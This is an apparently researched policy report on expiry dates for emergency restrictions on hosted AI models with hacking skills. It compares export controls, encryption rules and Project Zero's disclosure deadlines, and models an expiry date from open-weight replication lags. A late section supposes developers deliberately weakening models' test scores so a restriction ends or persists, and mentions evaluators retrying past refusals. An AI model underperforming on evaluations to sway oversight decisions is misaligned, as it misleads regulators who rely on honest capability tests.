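The alternative to an expiry date on an emergency AI restriction may be an order that lasts "until further notice", like the one Anthropic received in June 2026. Customers could not plan around that order either, because the Commerce Department could change or withdraw it at any time. An expiry date adds uncertainty compared with a permanent rule, but probably reduces it compared with an open-ended emergency order, as long as officials announce any renewal well before the deadline.

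## What do export controls and disclosure deadlines teach?

American export controls have often stayed in force long after buyers could get the same goods elsewhere, because they continued until officials agreed to end them. Security researchers who find a software flaw instead tell the software's maker at the start when they will publish it, and the maker has usually released a fix by then. An expiry date on an AI restriction would work more like the researchers' deadline, but there is no equivalent of a fix for a downloadable AI model.

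### The foreign availability test

US law already has a rule that resembles a replication trigger. The Commerce Department is supposed to stop controlling an export when the countries it is worried about can get a comparable item from someone else. Congress adopted this principle in 1977, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign Availability Determination Procedures and Criteria* sets out the current procedure.

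Anyone can petition the department to drop a control. The petitioner is usually an exporter at a disadvantage to foreign rivals, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign Availability Assessments Q&A Guidance*. An industry advisory committee can also certify that an item is available, and the commerce secretary can start a review without a petition. The evidence has to establish four things:

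- The target country makes the item or can get it from a third country.
- The source is outside the United States.
- The quantity is large enough to make the American control ineffective. For countries such as China and Russia, this means enough to meet their military needs.
- The quality is comparable in function, performance, service life and anything else that was a reason for the control.

The secretary has four months from the start of a petitioned review to decide, and five to publish the result. If the item passes the review, Commerce removes the licence requirement, after consulting allies where they share the control. The president can override the finding for six months, and for up to 12 more if talks are progressing. During that time the US government has to negotiate with the supplier's government to cut off the supply, and if the talks fail, the control ends.

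An open-weight model would meet the tests of availability and quantity almost as soon as its developer published it. Showing comparable quality would be as hard as it is in any measurement of the lag. Requiring a foreign source would be a mistake, because an attacker abroad can download Amazon's Ergo as easily as a Chinese model. The override wouldn't make sense either, because a foreign government can stop a factory from shipping machines but can't retrieve weights that people have already downloaded.

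The test also covers only items controlled for national security purposes, a formal category in the export rules. A letter to a single company, like the one Anthropic received in June 2026, may fall outside that category.

### Few reviews ended a control

Reviews were slow, and few ended a control. By July 1987 Commerce had opened 35 and finished nine, according to *Export Controls* (1988), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO. Two of the nine ended controls, on automatic saws for cutting silicon wafers and on a type of infrared detector. In three more, Commerce decided that the existing rules didn't require a licence, and it rejected the other four.

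The finished reviews took 16 months on average, although Congress had expected them to take 90 days. One unfinished review had been open for 47 months. The Commerce Department was reluctant to publish findings that the Defense Department disagreed with. Defense often disputed findings that an item was available abroad but had never disputed a finding that one wasn't. Delay favoured Defense because the control stayed in force while the departments argued.

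By then, both houses of Congress had passed bills to reverse this default and end the licence requirement if Commerce missed its deadline. The current regulation sets deadlines but has no provision ending the control if one is missed.

A more recent petition went better. In July 2014 a trade association argued that China was making its own plasma etching machines, which cut fine patterns into computer chips. American officials visited a Chinese manufacturer and a factory using one of its machines, and agreed. The notice in the Federal Register (2015) appeared 208 days after the petition. Even then the control remained, because the United States held it in common with the other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate export controls. Commerce therefore proposed that the group remove it. In May 2015 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2015) made the machines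 eligible for a licence exception.

Those 208 days are almost exactly the time from Claude Mythos Preview to Kimi K3.1 Pro. If someone had petitioned on the day Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos Preview, and the review had also taken 208 days, the restriction would have lasted about twice as long as the capability stayed scarce. But officials should be able to test an open-weight model much faster than they can inspect a foreign factory, as AISI did with Kimi K3.1 Pro.

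### Computer thresholds

In the 1990s the US government required a licence to export powerful computers to countries such as China, India and Russia. It rated computers in MTOPS, millions of theoretical operations per second, and controlled those above a threshold. Ordinary computers kept reaching the threshold, so presidents kept raising it. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (2002), they raised it seven times between 1993 and January 2002, nearly a thousandfold in total.

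| Announced | Licence needed above |
|---|---|
| January 1996 | 2,000 MTOPS for military users, 7,000 for civilian users |
| August 2000 | 28,000 MTOPS |
| January 2001 | 85,000 MTOPS |
| January 2002 | 190,000 MTOPS |

For civilian users, the threshold doubled about every 15 months between 1996 and 2002. The last two increases raised it almost sevenfold in 17 months.

GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) describes how officials set that year's export control thresholds for computers based on what the industry expected to produce within six months. In August, they expected computers rated at 26,000 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second) to be widely available early the next year, so they set the threshold at 28,000. In the Federal Register (2000), they called this a "realistic and enforceable control level".

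The export limit on single computers was already out of date, because by May 1999 engineers had linked ordinary computers into clusters rated at about 70,000 MTOPS. A buyer could assemble more computing power from uncontrolled parts than the government would let an American company sell in one machine. AI restrictions have a similar weakness, because an attacker can run a cheap open-weight model many times for the price of one run of an expensive closed one. A replication test that gives both models the same number of attempts would not account for this, just as rating single machines did not account for clusters.

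The January 2002 threshold increase came too early. The administration had predicted that ten companies would soon be selling servers close to the new threshold. GAO contacted all ten and found that only Unisys was making one and that several of the others had no plans to. Commerce officials hadn't done a foreign availability study because, they said, the industry had made its case informally. The State Department replied that clusters had made the controls ineffective anyway, but a Defense Department study had found that clusters did not match the performance of single machines.

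The forecast came from companies that would profit if officials believed it. A developer whose AI model is under restriction would have the same reason to announce that an open-weight model had caught up. Officials can check this claim by running the tests on the published weights, but they couldn't test a server that nobody had built yet.

Officials also had trouble replacing a bad measure. By 2000 government and industry experts agreed that MTOPS was outdated, and real performance could differ from the rating by a factor of two. But Congress had written the measure into law, and Commerce did not replace it until April 2006, in the Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006). GAO also complained that neither law nor regulation defined "widely available" or "uncontrollable", the standard for raising the threshold. An AI order should therefore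 name its tests and say who may update them when they stop being useful.

The comparison with computers fails because published models are harder to track. Even a weak licensing system gave officials some idea of who was buying the largest machines. Commerce received 16 applications in 2001 for computers at or above 85,000 MTOPS, and approved 15. It could also ask to inspect a computer after delivery, although it had more than 700 such checks outstanding in China. People can download a published model without applying for a licence, and nobody can check where all the copies went.

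### Encryption

Encryption software is more like model weights, because people can copy it at almost no cost. The US government treated strong encryption as a munition until November 1996, when President Clinton moved it to the Commerce Department's control list. He also exempted it from mandatory foreign availability reviews, although it would probably have met the test for foreign availability.

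At first the administration relaxed the controls in exchange for "key recovery", which would let the authorities obtain the keys to encrypted messages. For two years companies could export products with keys of up to 56 bits if they committed to developing key recovery. The administration backed away from this requirement in 1998, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*.

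Foreign companies were meanwhile selling their own cryptographic products. In 1999, George Washington University's *Survey of World Wide Availability of Cryptographic Products* identified 805 from 35 countries, 149 more than in December 1997. The project's page describes the survey as "arguably leading to changes" in the controls.

In January 2000 the government relented, and the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) allowed companies to export any encryption to individuals, businesses and other non-government users almost everywhere. Companies could also sell retail encryption products to foreign governments. WilmerHale's *New Encryption Export Regulations May Be Changed Again Soon* notes that comparable foreign products had been readily available while the strict rules were in force.

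At least 656 foreign products existed by December 1997, so the controls probably outlasted the scarcity by two years or more. This estimate is rough because the count doesn't show how many products were strong. The controls ended after years of criticism from companies and privacy groups, without any formal finding that they had stopped working.

Lifting restrictions on encryption was also safer than lifting them on a hacking model would be, because a hacking model can be used against other people. Encryption mainly protects the person using it, although it hinders police and spies. But encryption runs on any computer, so it could spread among casual users faster than the largest open-weight models can.

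### A control that lapses after a year

Since 2012 Commerce has also had a class of export control, 0Y521, with a built-in expiry date. Akin Gump's *BIS Publishes a Temporary Unilateral Control on a Type of Machine Learning* (2020) describes it as a quick way to control something that no existing rule covers. The classification lapses after one year unless Commerce extends it, normally to a total of no more than three years. If Commerce has not moved the item to another class by then, the item becomes EAR99, a catch-all category, according to Export Compliance Daily (2020). Most EAR99 exports need no licence.

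To extend a control, the government must also have proposed it to one of the international export-control groups, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Controls for Geospatial Imagery Software Extended*. This requirement raises c, the cost of renewal in the earlier model of sunset clauses.

In January 2020, Commerce applied the class to software that trained neural networks to find objects in satellite images and similar data. Exporters needed a licence for every country except Canada. The definition was narrow because a program had to meet four technical conditions, one of which was matching the rotation of objects in the images (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2020).

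The Bureau of Industry and Security (2021) extended the control on 6 January 2021, exactly a year after it began, so exporters who had hoped it would lapse got almost no notice. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) extended it again the next January. This second extension, which ran through 5 January 2023 according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Controls Extended for Geospatial Imagery Software*, used up the normal three years. The software became EAR99 after that date unless Commerce reclassified it or found grounds for a further extension.

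The one-year limit therefore twice failed to end the control. A proposal to other countries shows that officials still want a control, but it doesn't show that the capability is still scarce. An AI restriction could instead require officials to publish a new comparison with the best open-weight models before each extension. The periods would also have to be much shorter, since three years is several times the open-weight lag. Still, Commerce already had a template for a temporary control when it sent Anthropic a letter with no end date in June 2026.

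### The best delay before publishing a flaw

A researcher who finds a flaw in software usually tells its maker and keeps the details secret while the maker prepares a patch. Secrecy protects users, but it also removes some of the pressure to hurry. In *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (2008), Ashish Arora, Rahul Telang and Hao Xu modelled how long the secrecy should last. They found that companies typically patch more slowly than is best for society, because users bear much of the harm from an attack. A publication deadline can correct this by giving the company more to lose from delay.

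A simplified version shows how the deadline works. Suppose a patch released after t days costs the company k/t, because faster work is more expensive. Users lose ℓ a day while the flaw is secret and unpatched, and h a day once it is public and unpatched. The company bears only a share s of these losses. With no deadline, it minimises

k/t + sℓt,

so it releases the patch after √(k/(sℓ)) days. The best time for the company and its users together is √(k/ℓ) days. If that is 90 days and the company bears a quarter of the losses, it will take 180.

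Now suppose the researcher promises to publish the flaw on a fixed day, and users' losses are four times as high after publication. For any deadline between 90 and 180 days, the company releases its patch on the day of the deadline, so a 90-day deadline produces the best result. With a 45-day deadline, the company still takes 90 days, and attackers can read about the unrepaired flaw for the last 45.

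Announcing when an AI restriction will end could put similar pressure on defenders, especially companies with large security teams. Many volunteer maintainers are more like the company with the 45-day deadline, because they can't work faster even when the date is close. An official also has less control over the date than the researcher in this model, because someone else may publish an equivalent AI model first.

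Arora, Telang and Xu also found that a longer period of secrecy doesn't always produce a better patch. If some users can protect themselves without a patch, for example by switching off the affected feature, the best disclosure deadline is shorter.

### Google's 90-day rule

Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, has applied disclosure deadlines to more than 2,000 flaws. Its researchers had previously let companies decide when to publish details of a flaw. Under that approach, many fixes took over six months and some never came, according to Google Project Zero (2019).

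Under Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy*, companies now have 90 days to release a patch for a flaw. If they meet the deadline, Project Zero publishes the details 30 days after the patch, which gives users time to install it. In the policy's example, a flaw patched on day 47 is published on day 77. A company that commits to releasing a patch by day 104 can get a 14-day grace period. If attackers are already using the flaw, the deadline is seven days.

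Google introduced the grace period in February 2015. Its results from then until July 2025 were as follows.

| Result | Flaws | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Patched within 90 days | 1,629 | 84.5% |
| Patched in the grace period | 238 | 12.4% |
| Published without a patch | 60 | 3.1% |

Before the grace period, Google published 35 of 204 flaws (17%) without a patch. About 15% of the later flaws were also still unpatched after 90 days, so the extra two weeks probably account for most of the improvement. A short extension can evidently prevent a lot of harm without making the deadline meaningless, if whoever requests it must commit to a date.

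Google has made larger exceptions in only 10 of 2,103 cases. The longest was for Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in processor chips, which stayed secret for 216 days. American presidents can also extend national emergencies alone, but they do so routinely. Google's researchers probably have more reason than presidents to refuse an extension. If they gave one company extra time, every other company would ask for it, and the researchers don't get the blame for a slow patch.

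Google's Project Zero credits its deadlines with a 40% faster response from one company and twice as many security updates from another. These are Google's own figures, and companies might have become faster anyway. Project Zero also acknowledges that some companies have prioritized its reports over reports without deadlines, so some of the gain may have come from delaying other repairs.

That would be a bigger problem with AI-generated reports. Anthropic reported 3,491 flaws to open-source projects between 22 May and 2 November 2026, more than Project Zero reported in its first 11 years. If every report has a deadline, a deadline no longer gets a flaw fixed ahead of the others.

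### How AI changes the deadline

Project Zero changed its disclosure policy in July 2025 but kept its 90-day deadline, which was still in place in June 2026. Willis (2025) announced a trial in which the team publicly names the affected company and product, and the date the deadline expires, within about a week of reporting a flaw. It keeps the details of the flaw secret. The trial also covers flaws found by Big Sleep, a Google AI system. Its aim is to help companies that build on other people's software prepare to pass on a patch, rather than to respond to AI attacks.

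AI weakens one of Project Zero's arguments for publishing unpatched flaws. The team maintains that publication gives attackers little help, because turning a report into a practical attack takes substantial further work. But AI can now do much of that work, as GLM-5.3 did with Mozilla's fixes for Firefox. The 30 days between releasing a patch and publishing the details also protect users less if attackers can work out the flaw from the patch in two days.

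AI also strengthens the case for deadlines. Google (2015) argued that skilled attackers often already know about a flaw when a researcher reports it. This should happen more often as more people can search the same code with similar models.

In the simplified model, these changes point towards shorter deadlines. If AI doubles the daily losses from secret flaws and halves the cost of patching, the best time √(k/ℓ) falls from 90 days to 45. If losses after publication double too, the company will meet the new deadline. But the cost of patching may not have fallen for volunteers who have to check thousands of reports, and a deadline too short for them exposes their users.

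### Publishing weights and reopening a hosted model

A 90-day disclosure rule is a poor guide to when a developer should publish weights. A published flaw becomes less dangerous as users install the patch, but a published model keeps its hacking skills and can look for new flaws in any software, including programs written after its release. Software makers also often need a second attempt at a patch. Project Zero has seen patches that were incomplete or introduced another flaw, and the makers could send out a further update. A model's developer can't patch the copies people already have.

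The open-weight lag is a better guide to when a government should restore public access to a hosted model, because that decision is easier to reverse. A researcher can't withdraw a published flaw, and the government couldn't recall encryption software after allowing its export. An official who ends a restriction on a hosted model too early can impose it again, though this would not undo any attacks in the meantime or delete a rival model trained on the hosted model's answers.

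## How would an expiry date be calculated?

A restriction should expire on the day when keeping it longer would probably do more harm than good. An official can estimate that day from past lags and a judgement about how the restriction's harms compare with its benefits. For hacking, based on the lags of 2026, that day would come about five to seven months after the closed model's release. An open-weight model may match the closed model earlier or later, so the date works best alongside regular tests of new open-weight models.

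### The best day to stop

Let S(t) be the probability that no open-weight match exists t days after the closed model's release. It starts at 1 and falls towards 0. Let c be what each day of restriction costs legitimate users. The daily benefit has two parts: r, which remains even after replication, and b, which lasts only while the capability is scarce. Keeping casual wrongdoers away from a convenient product would be part of r. If the restriction starts on the day of release and lasts T days, its expected value is

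V(T) = ∫₀ᵀ [b·S(t) + r − c] dt.

One more day adds b·S(T) + r − c. This amount shrinks as a match becomes more likely, and the best T is the day it reaches zero:

S(T) = (c − r)/b.

If c is 40% of b and r is zero, the restriction should expire when the chance that the capability is still scarce has fallen to 40%. If r is instead 10% of b, the restriction should expire when that chance has fallen to 30%.

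If c is greater than b + r, the restriction does more harm than good even on its first day, so the official should never impose it. If c is less than r, the restriction is worth keeping even when anyone can download an equivalent model, so it should never expire. An official who issues an order with no end date and no other plan for ending it is in effect assuming that c is less than r.

Commey addresses the related problem of how long defenders should have a model before its developer publishes the weights. Using invented values, Commey calculates 1.72 years. Waiting is more valuable in this case because publication is irreversible and the example's attackers are slow to find a substitute. Commey warns against treating 1.72 years as a recommendation because it is close to the search's two-year limit.

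### An illustration with four lags

Raschka gives lags of 64, 71, 95 and 130 days for four models that led the open field when they came out. The simplest estimate of S(t) is the share of these lags longer than t days. It is 1 until day 64, 0.75 until day 71, 0.5 until day 95, 0.25 until day 130 and zero after that.

The table shows the best expiry date for three invented cost ratios, with r = 0. It gives the restriction's value in days of full benefit, so a value of 43 means the restriction is worth the same as 43 cost-free days of scarcity.

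| Cost ratio c/b | Best expiry | Value if it ends then | Value if it ends on day 180 | Worse than no restriction after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | Day 71 | 27 | −18 | Day 150 |
| 0.4 | Day 95 | 43 | 18 | Day 225 |
| 0.2 | Day 130 | 64 | 54 | Day 450 |

Small errors in the date matter little. With a cost ratio of 0.4, expiry on day 71 would lose only 6% of the best value, and expiry on day 130 would lose 12%. Large errors are much worse when the restriction ends too late than when it ends too early. Ending too early loses some protection, but the burden of a restriction that never ends eventually outweighs all the protection it gave.

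Raschka's figure of 175 days for Amazon's Ergo doesn't belong in this calculation. When Ergo was released, the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which had a higher score, had already been public for 27 days, so Ergo didn't make a new level of performance openly available.

Four lags are too few to base a real expiry date on. If the next lag comes from the same distribution, there is a 40% chance that it will be shorter than 64 days or longer than 130. After day 71, when two of the four matches had arrived, the estimate of S is 0.5, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.07 to 0.93. The longest lag in yaroslavvb's larger sample, 9.8 months, is more than twice Raschka's longest. Both analyses also start from an open model and look back to the closed model it matched, so an official restricting a particular closed model should expect a longer lag.

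### The same calculation for hacking

The hacking lags of 2026 give later dates. One set has a single lag for each open-weight release: 131 days for GLM-5.2, 148 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, about 150 for DeepSeek V4 Pro and about 176 for GLM-5.3. The GLM-5.3 figure assumes that Z.ai published the weights on schedule. Two of these models also have a longer estimate. GLM-5.2 was 204 days behind on AISI's simulated corporate network, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 211 days behind if the comparison starts with Mythos Preview. The last column uses those two figures.

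| Cost ratio c/b | General capability | Hacking, shorter estimates | Hacking, longer estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | Day 71 | Day 148 | Day 176 |
| 0.4 | Day 95 | Day 150 | Day 204 |
| 0.2 | Day 130 | Day 176 | Day 211 |

The choice of tests and starting model moves the date by four to eight weeks, while tripling the cost ratio moves it by four or five weeks. An official should therefore decide what the restriction is meant to keep scarce before arguing about exact costs.

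Mythos Preview provides a rough check. When Anthropic announced it on 7 April 2026, AISI's internal tests from 2025 had shown lags of six to ten months. If every lag in that range was equally likely, a cost ratio of 0.4 would have set the expiry for 18 December, 44 days after Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights. Using the 95 days from the general index would have set it for 11 July, 116 days before their release.

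The average lag isn't enough to set a date, because the spread matters too. With Commey's constant rate λ and an average lag of 1/λ, the best date for r = 0 would be

T = ln(b/c)/λ.

With an average lag of five months (roughly the average of the shorter hacking estimates), this gives an expiry on day 78, 139 or 245 for the three cost ratios. Using the recorded lags instead gives day 148, 150 or 176. The recorded lags are close together, so an early expiry gives up nearly certain protection and a late one adds almost none.

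### Restrictions that start late

A government may impose a restriction when the closed model has already been out for some time. If a days have passed without a match, the probability that the capability stays scarce for another t days is

S(a + t)/S(a).

The official sets this equal to (c − r)/b and solves for t. Suppose the restriction starts on day 80 and the four general lags apply. Two of them, 64 and 71 days, are no longer possible. With a cost ratio of 0.4, the restriction should run for 50 days, to day 130. If the official had set the date at release, the restriction would have ended on day 95. The late restriction is shorter, but it should end later because the capability has already proved harder to match than usual.

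The shorter hacking estimates need no such adjustment until day 131. The Commerce Department issued its order on 12 June 2026, 66 days after Mythos Preview was announced. At a cost ratio of 0.4, the order would have expired 150 days after the announcement, on 4 September, which is 84 days after it was issued.

### Benefits that shrink over time

Defenders may fix the easiest and most dangerous flaws first, so that each further week of scarcity is worth less to them. Suppose the benefit b halves every 90 days. The condition for the best date becomes

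b·2^(−T/90)·S(T) = c − r.

On the shorter hacking estimates, with r = 0, the three cost ratios (c/b on the first day) now give expiry on day 66, 119 or 148. The first two dates come before any recorded match. In those two cases, the restriction should end while the capability is still scarce, because defenders have already had most of the benefit.

This correction works better for a company with a large security team than for a volunteer project that has patched few of its reported flaws. If repairs start slowly, the benefit may rise before it falls, so more than one date can satisfy the equation. The official then has to compare the total value V(T) at each date.

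Attackers can also get the capability through theft, resale or a bypass, which makes the expiry date earlier. An official can account for this by multiplying S(t) by the probability that none of these has yet succeeded. If such routes succeed once a year on average, and b is constant, the hacking dates become days 131, 148 and 150. Commey also corrects in the other direction, for the time attackers need to put a published model to use. If that takes two weeks, every date set by a match moves two weeks later.

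### Where the costs and benefits would come from

Nobody has measured b, c or r for an AI restriction. Commey lists six missing measurements, several of which correspond to terms in the formula. One is how much harm would come from attackers who act only when access is easy, which determines r. Another is how often a provider's controls block legitimate defensive work and how long it takes to get an exception, which is part of c. A third is the time between getting a model and having working protection in place, which affects b.

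Until someone measures these values, the formula is more useful for checking a proposed date than for producing one. With the shorter hacking estimates and a constant b, the lag justifies only dates between day 131 and day 176. A proposal for 90 days needs another justification, such as benefits that shrink quickly. Someone who proposes a year must believe that the restriction still does more good than harm after replication. Officials could be asked to publish the values of b, c and r that they think justify their date, so that critics can dispute those values.

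### A date, a trigger or both

A fixed date is the simplest design because an official can write it in one line and nobody has to test anything. However, it can't adjust if open-weight models match the restricted model earlier or later than expected. A fixed delay also doesn't have to be based on the lag. Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025) propose in *Position* that developers publish a small version of each frontier model one to three months after the original, which gives them time to add safeguards and check security.

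A replication trigger responds to the match itself, but only as fast as somebody can test for it. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 is dated 22 days after the model's release, and AISI published its result for Kimi K3.1 Pro 34 days after the weights came out. UK AISI and CAISI finished their preliminary report on Kimi K3 in only a week, but they ran just a few tests.

The third design combines the first two. The restriction expires on a set date but ends sooner if tests find an open-weight model that matches the restricted one. Officials can renew it for 30 days at a time, but only if they have published results showing that no leading open-weight model then available matches the restricted one. If a plausible rival is still untested on the expiry date, the restriction lapses.

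The next table compares the designs on the four general lags, with a cost ratio of 0.4 and r = 0. An instant, perfect trigger would be worth 54 days of full benefit.

| Design | Tests take 22 days | Tests take 34 days | Nobody runs the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expiry on day 95 | 43 | 43 | 43 |
| Trigger only | 45 | 40 | Negative after day 225 |
| Day 95, with early ending and 30-day renewals | 47 | 46 | 43 |

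The combined design does at least as well as the others in every column, but its advantage is small when the tests work. It mainly protects against a testing body that is slow, short of money or under pressure not to announce a match, because the restriction then ends on the original date instead of continuing indefinitely. But a lack of testing can also end a restriction that is still useful, as it would here if the lag were 130 days.

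Requiring published results also makes renewal harder. Emergency measures rarely ended when a signed notice was enough to renew them. The results should cover the defenders' progress too. Commey recommends tying a defender-first window to concrete milestones, such as tested patches and the number of open-source components covered. A government could refuse to renew if the selected defenders had missed their milestones. Commey also lists events that should reopen a decision before its planned review, including new foreign weights, a large fall in the cost of running models and evidence that people have removed a model's safeguards.

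### Who runs the tests

CAISI and AISI are the obvious choice to run the tests, since they have already compared several open-weight models with the closed frontier. But CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which issued the order against Anthropic in June, so CAISI would be judging whether its own department's restriction was still useful. A joint test with AISI would make the result easier to trust. A restriction order would also have to assign the testing, since the White House framework covers only closed models.

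Small choices in how a test is set up can decide whether a model counts as a match. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2's weights and ran them on its own servers, because results from Z.ai's service or another company's might differ. It tested the closed models with their outer safeguards switched off, so that refusals didn't make them look less capable. For the mathematics tests, it used a prompt from Z.ai, and scores were 5 to 10% lower without it. AISI got past DeepSeek V4 Pro's occasional refusals by trying again, but made no special effort to maximize the open models' performance. Attackers would make that effort, so a replication test should include it.

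The same test can give one model two different scores, as ExploitBench did for GLM-5.2. The testers should therefore run the restricted and open-weight models together, with identical settings.

### Which tests count

The expiry date depends heavily on the threshold, as Kimi K3's results show. Kimi K3 completed the attack on AISI's simulated network once, so a trigger that required one success could have ended the restriction on Mythos 5 in July 2026. A trigger that required exploiting a browser flaw to run code in ExploitBench would have kept the restriction in place. An order should name the skill that justified it and set the threshold for that skill.

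The threshold can also be lower than the restricted model's level, since GLM-5.3 wrote working Firefox exploits before it matched Mythos Preview. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that the exploits needed only one click from the victim. If an order is meant to prevent such attacks, its threshold should be the ability to carry them out.

Private tests are harder to train for, but any test needs to be checked for quality. According to Mantell and Stewart, Epoch AI reviewed a batch of benchmarks in October 2026 and graded one as verified and three as flawed. It could not judge four others because too little information about them had been published. The order should also specify which version of each test to use.

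### How sure the testers must be

Test scores are uncertain, so the order needs a rule for close results. Epoch AI's data from May 2026 show how much the rule matters. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model released on 20 April, scored 151.6 on the general index (interval 148.4 to 159.3). GPT-5.5, released three days later, scored 158.2 (interval 155.4 to 165.8), so the two intervals overlap.

If overlapping intervals counted as a match, Kimi K2.6 would have matched GPT-5.5 before GPT-5.5 was released. If the open model's whole interval had to lie above the closed model's score, Kimi K2.6 would not have matched even GPT-5, which scored 150.0 and was already eight months old. Much of the uncertainty probably affects both models' scores in the same way, so testers should estimate the uncertainty in the difference between them.

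The expiry formula also provides a rule for deciding how sure to be. If the testers think there is a probability p that a match exists, another day of restriction is worth b(1 − p) + r − c. The restriction should end once

p > 1 − (c − r)/b.

With r = 0 and a cost ratio of 0.4, the testers need to be 60% sure of a match. The usual 95% threshold makes sense only if the cost ratio is 0.05, meaning a day of restriction does a twentieth as much harm as good. Epoch AI's looser rule, which counts a match when the open model comes out ahead in 5% of recalculations, makes sense only if the ratio is 0.95.

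These recalculations account for uncertainty in the scores, but not for whether the tests resemble real attacks, so the testers have to use their judgement to allow for that. They also need enough attempts to tell whether one model is better than another. Kimi K3 completed the network attack once in ten tries, and one of the leading closed models did so six times. If the two models were equally good, a difference at least that large would occur by chance about 6% of the time.

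### How people could game the measure

The restricted developer wants an open-weight model to match its own in the tests. It could make its own model look weaker in the first comparison, which would lower the score an open-weight model has to reach. Testers can make this harder by measuring the restricted model themselves before anyone sets the threshold. A developer that also publishes open-weight models could release a plausible match just before the expiry date, leaving officials with an untested model and no right to renew. A single two-week extension to finish the tests would remove most of the advantage of a late release.

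Developers of open-weight models often claim to have caught up with closed models. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in capability, but CAISI found it well below even Opus 4.6 on a private programming test. Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro's scores before publishing its weights, so nobody outside the company could check them at first, as Maier (2026) points out in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*. A trigger should therefore depend only on independent tests of published weights.

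An open developer may also have a reason to score low, because its products are more attractive while an American rival is under restriction. It could keep a model just below the threshold on the named tests but strong at everything else. Constantin reports that Moonshot cut Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking skills while promoting the model as a rival to the best American ones at coding, which shows that this is technically possible. There is no sign that Moonshot was trying to prolong a restriction, and the cuts may well have made the model safer. Attackers may be able to restore the missing skills, so testers could spend a fixed sum on retraining each model and use the higher of its scores before and after.

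Officials who want to keep a restriction could also game the measure by picking a test that no open-weight model passes, such as the hardest of AISI's new simulated networks, which Claude Mythos 5 also failed. A test that the restricted model fails too can't show that the model's capability is still scarce, so the order should count only tests on which that model did clearly better than the open-weight models available when the restriction began.

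## Should emergency restrictions carry expiry dates tied to the lag?

An emergency order that shuts people out of a hosted model should have an expiry date. The open-weight lag is a good guide to how late that date can be when the concern is the model's hacking skills, but a poor one when the concern is biology. The lag also gives no reason to drop identity checks. None of the main American proposals of 2026 ties an expiry date to a measured lag, although one House bill would make emergency orders expire after 45 or 90 days.

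Most of the public argument has been about whether the government should restrict hosted models at all, and whether it should act against open-weight models instead.

### Short restrictions or none

David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, objected in June 2026 after the government restricted models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* quotes him as saying that Trump had chosen to win the AI race by favouring innovation, and that "we deviate from that strategy at our peril". The venture capitalist Paul Kedrosky expected investors to value AI companies less if officials could delay their best products. The critics mainly feared that restrictions would slow American developers but not Chinese ones.

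Customers moved towards Chinese open-weight models that summer, but price was probably a bigger reason than the restrictions. Mozilla tracks traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models. DeepSeek overtook Google for first place there on 3 August, almost a month after both government restrictions had ended. Mozilla also reports that the best open model scores three points below the best closed model on a general index and costs 60% as much. American companies don't seem to have lost the market because of restrictions that lasted two or three weeks, but one that lasted most of a year might do much more damage.

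The case for having no restriction at all depends on how close the open-weight rivals are, because restrictions would protect nobody if those rivals had already caught up with the restricted models. Axios cited two security evaluations in which Chinese systems had already matched the best American ones at hacking. But AISI's tests in July put the lag at four to seven months, and no open-weight model is known to have matched the Mythos models before November.

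Some investors and executives worried more about unpredictability than about the restrictions themselves. Mark Pincus, who has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, told Axios that he supports clear regulation but that "it's hard to build when there's a moving target". An expiry date would partly address this complaint.

### A legal power to block releases

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for a stronger government power over AI releases two days before the Commerce Department's order against his company. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he proposed regulating frontier models the way the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. Independent testers would check each model for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The government could then block or reverse a release, subject to protections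 against political favouritism.

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) lists ways to limit this power. Congress could require the agency to seek a restriction in court instead of imposing one itself. Congress could also let the agency act only on specific violations, such as a missing evaluation or an evaluator's finding of significant catastrophic risk, and not on its own view of the danger. In an imminent emergency the agency could act before going to court, but its measures would be "reversed after a set period if a court does not uphold them". Anthropic doesn't suggest how long that period should be.

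The framework would also hold all covered models of equal capability to the same standard. This could work as a weak replication trigger, since officials who let one company publish an open-weight model could hardly keep restricting another company's equivalent hosted model. It would do little about Chinese models, because American officials have no practical way to hold them to any standard.

OpenAI published its own proposal eight days before Anthropic's. The evaluator in OpenAI's proposal could not block a release, according to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026). Sacks rejected Anthropic's stronger version and said that Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences. Kahn (2026) replied in Fortune that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. Officials restricted two companies' models in June 2026 without a permanent agency,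 and with less process, though such an agency could well be slow.

### Acting against open-weight models

Some officials would rather slow down the open-weight models, which would keep restrictions on hosted models useful for longer. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) describes several attempts in 2025. The Commerce Department considered putting Chinese laboratories on its Entity List, which cuts foreign organisations off from American trade unless they have a licence. The White House considered making American companies liable for security breaches if they hosted Chinese models. Officials who feared stifling innovation blocked these plans, but the success of Kimi K3 revived them in July 2026.

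*White House says there's no need to restrict 'open source' AI* (O'Brien, 2024) reports that an earlier administration decided against restricting open-weight models "for now". The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, had compared restricting weights with monitoring them and with promoting openness. NTIA's *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models* notes that if other capable countries don't impose similar limits, "the risks will persist regardless of U.S. policy". The models of 2024 were far less dangerous, so the decision is out of date, but the problem of other countries not imposing limits has grown because the leading open-weight models are now Chinese.

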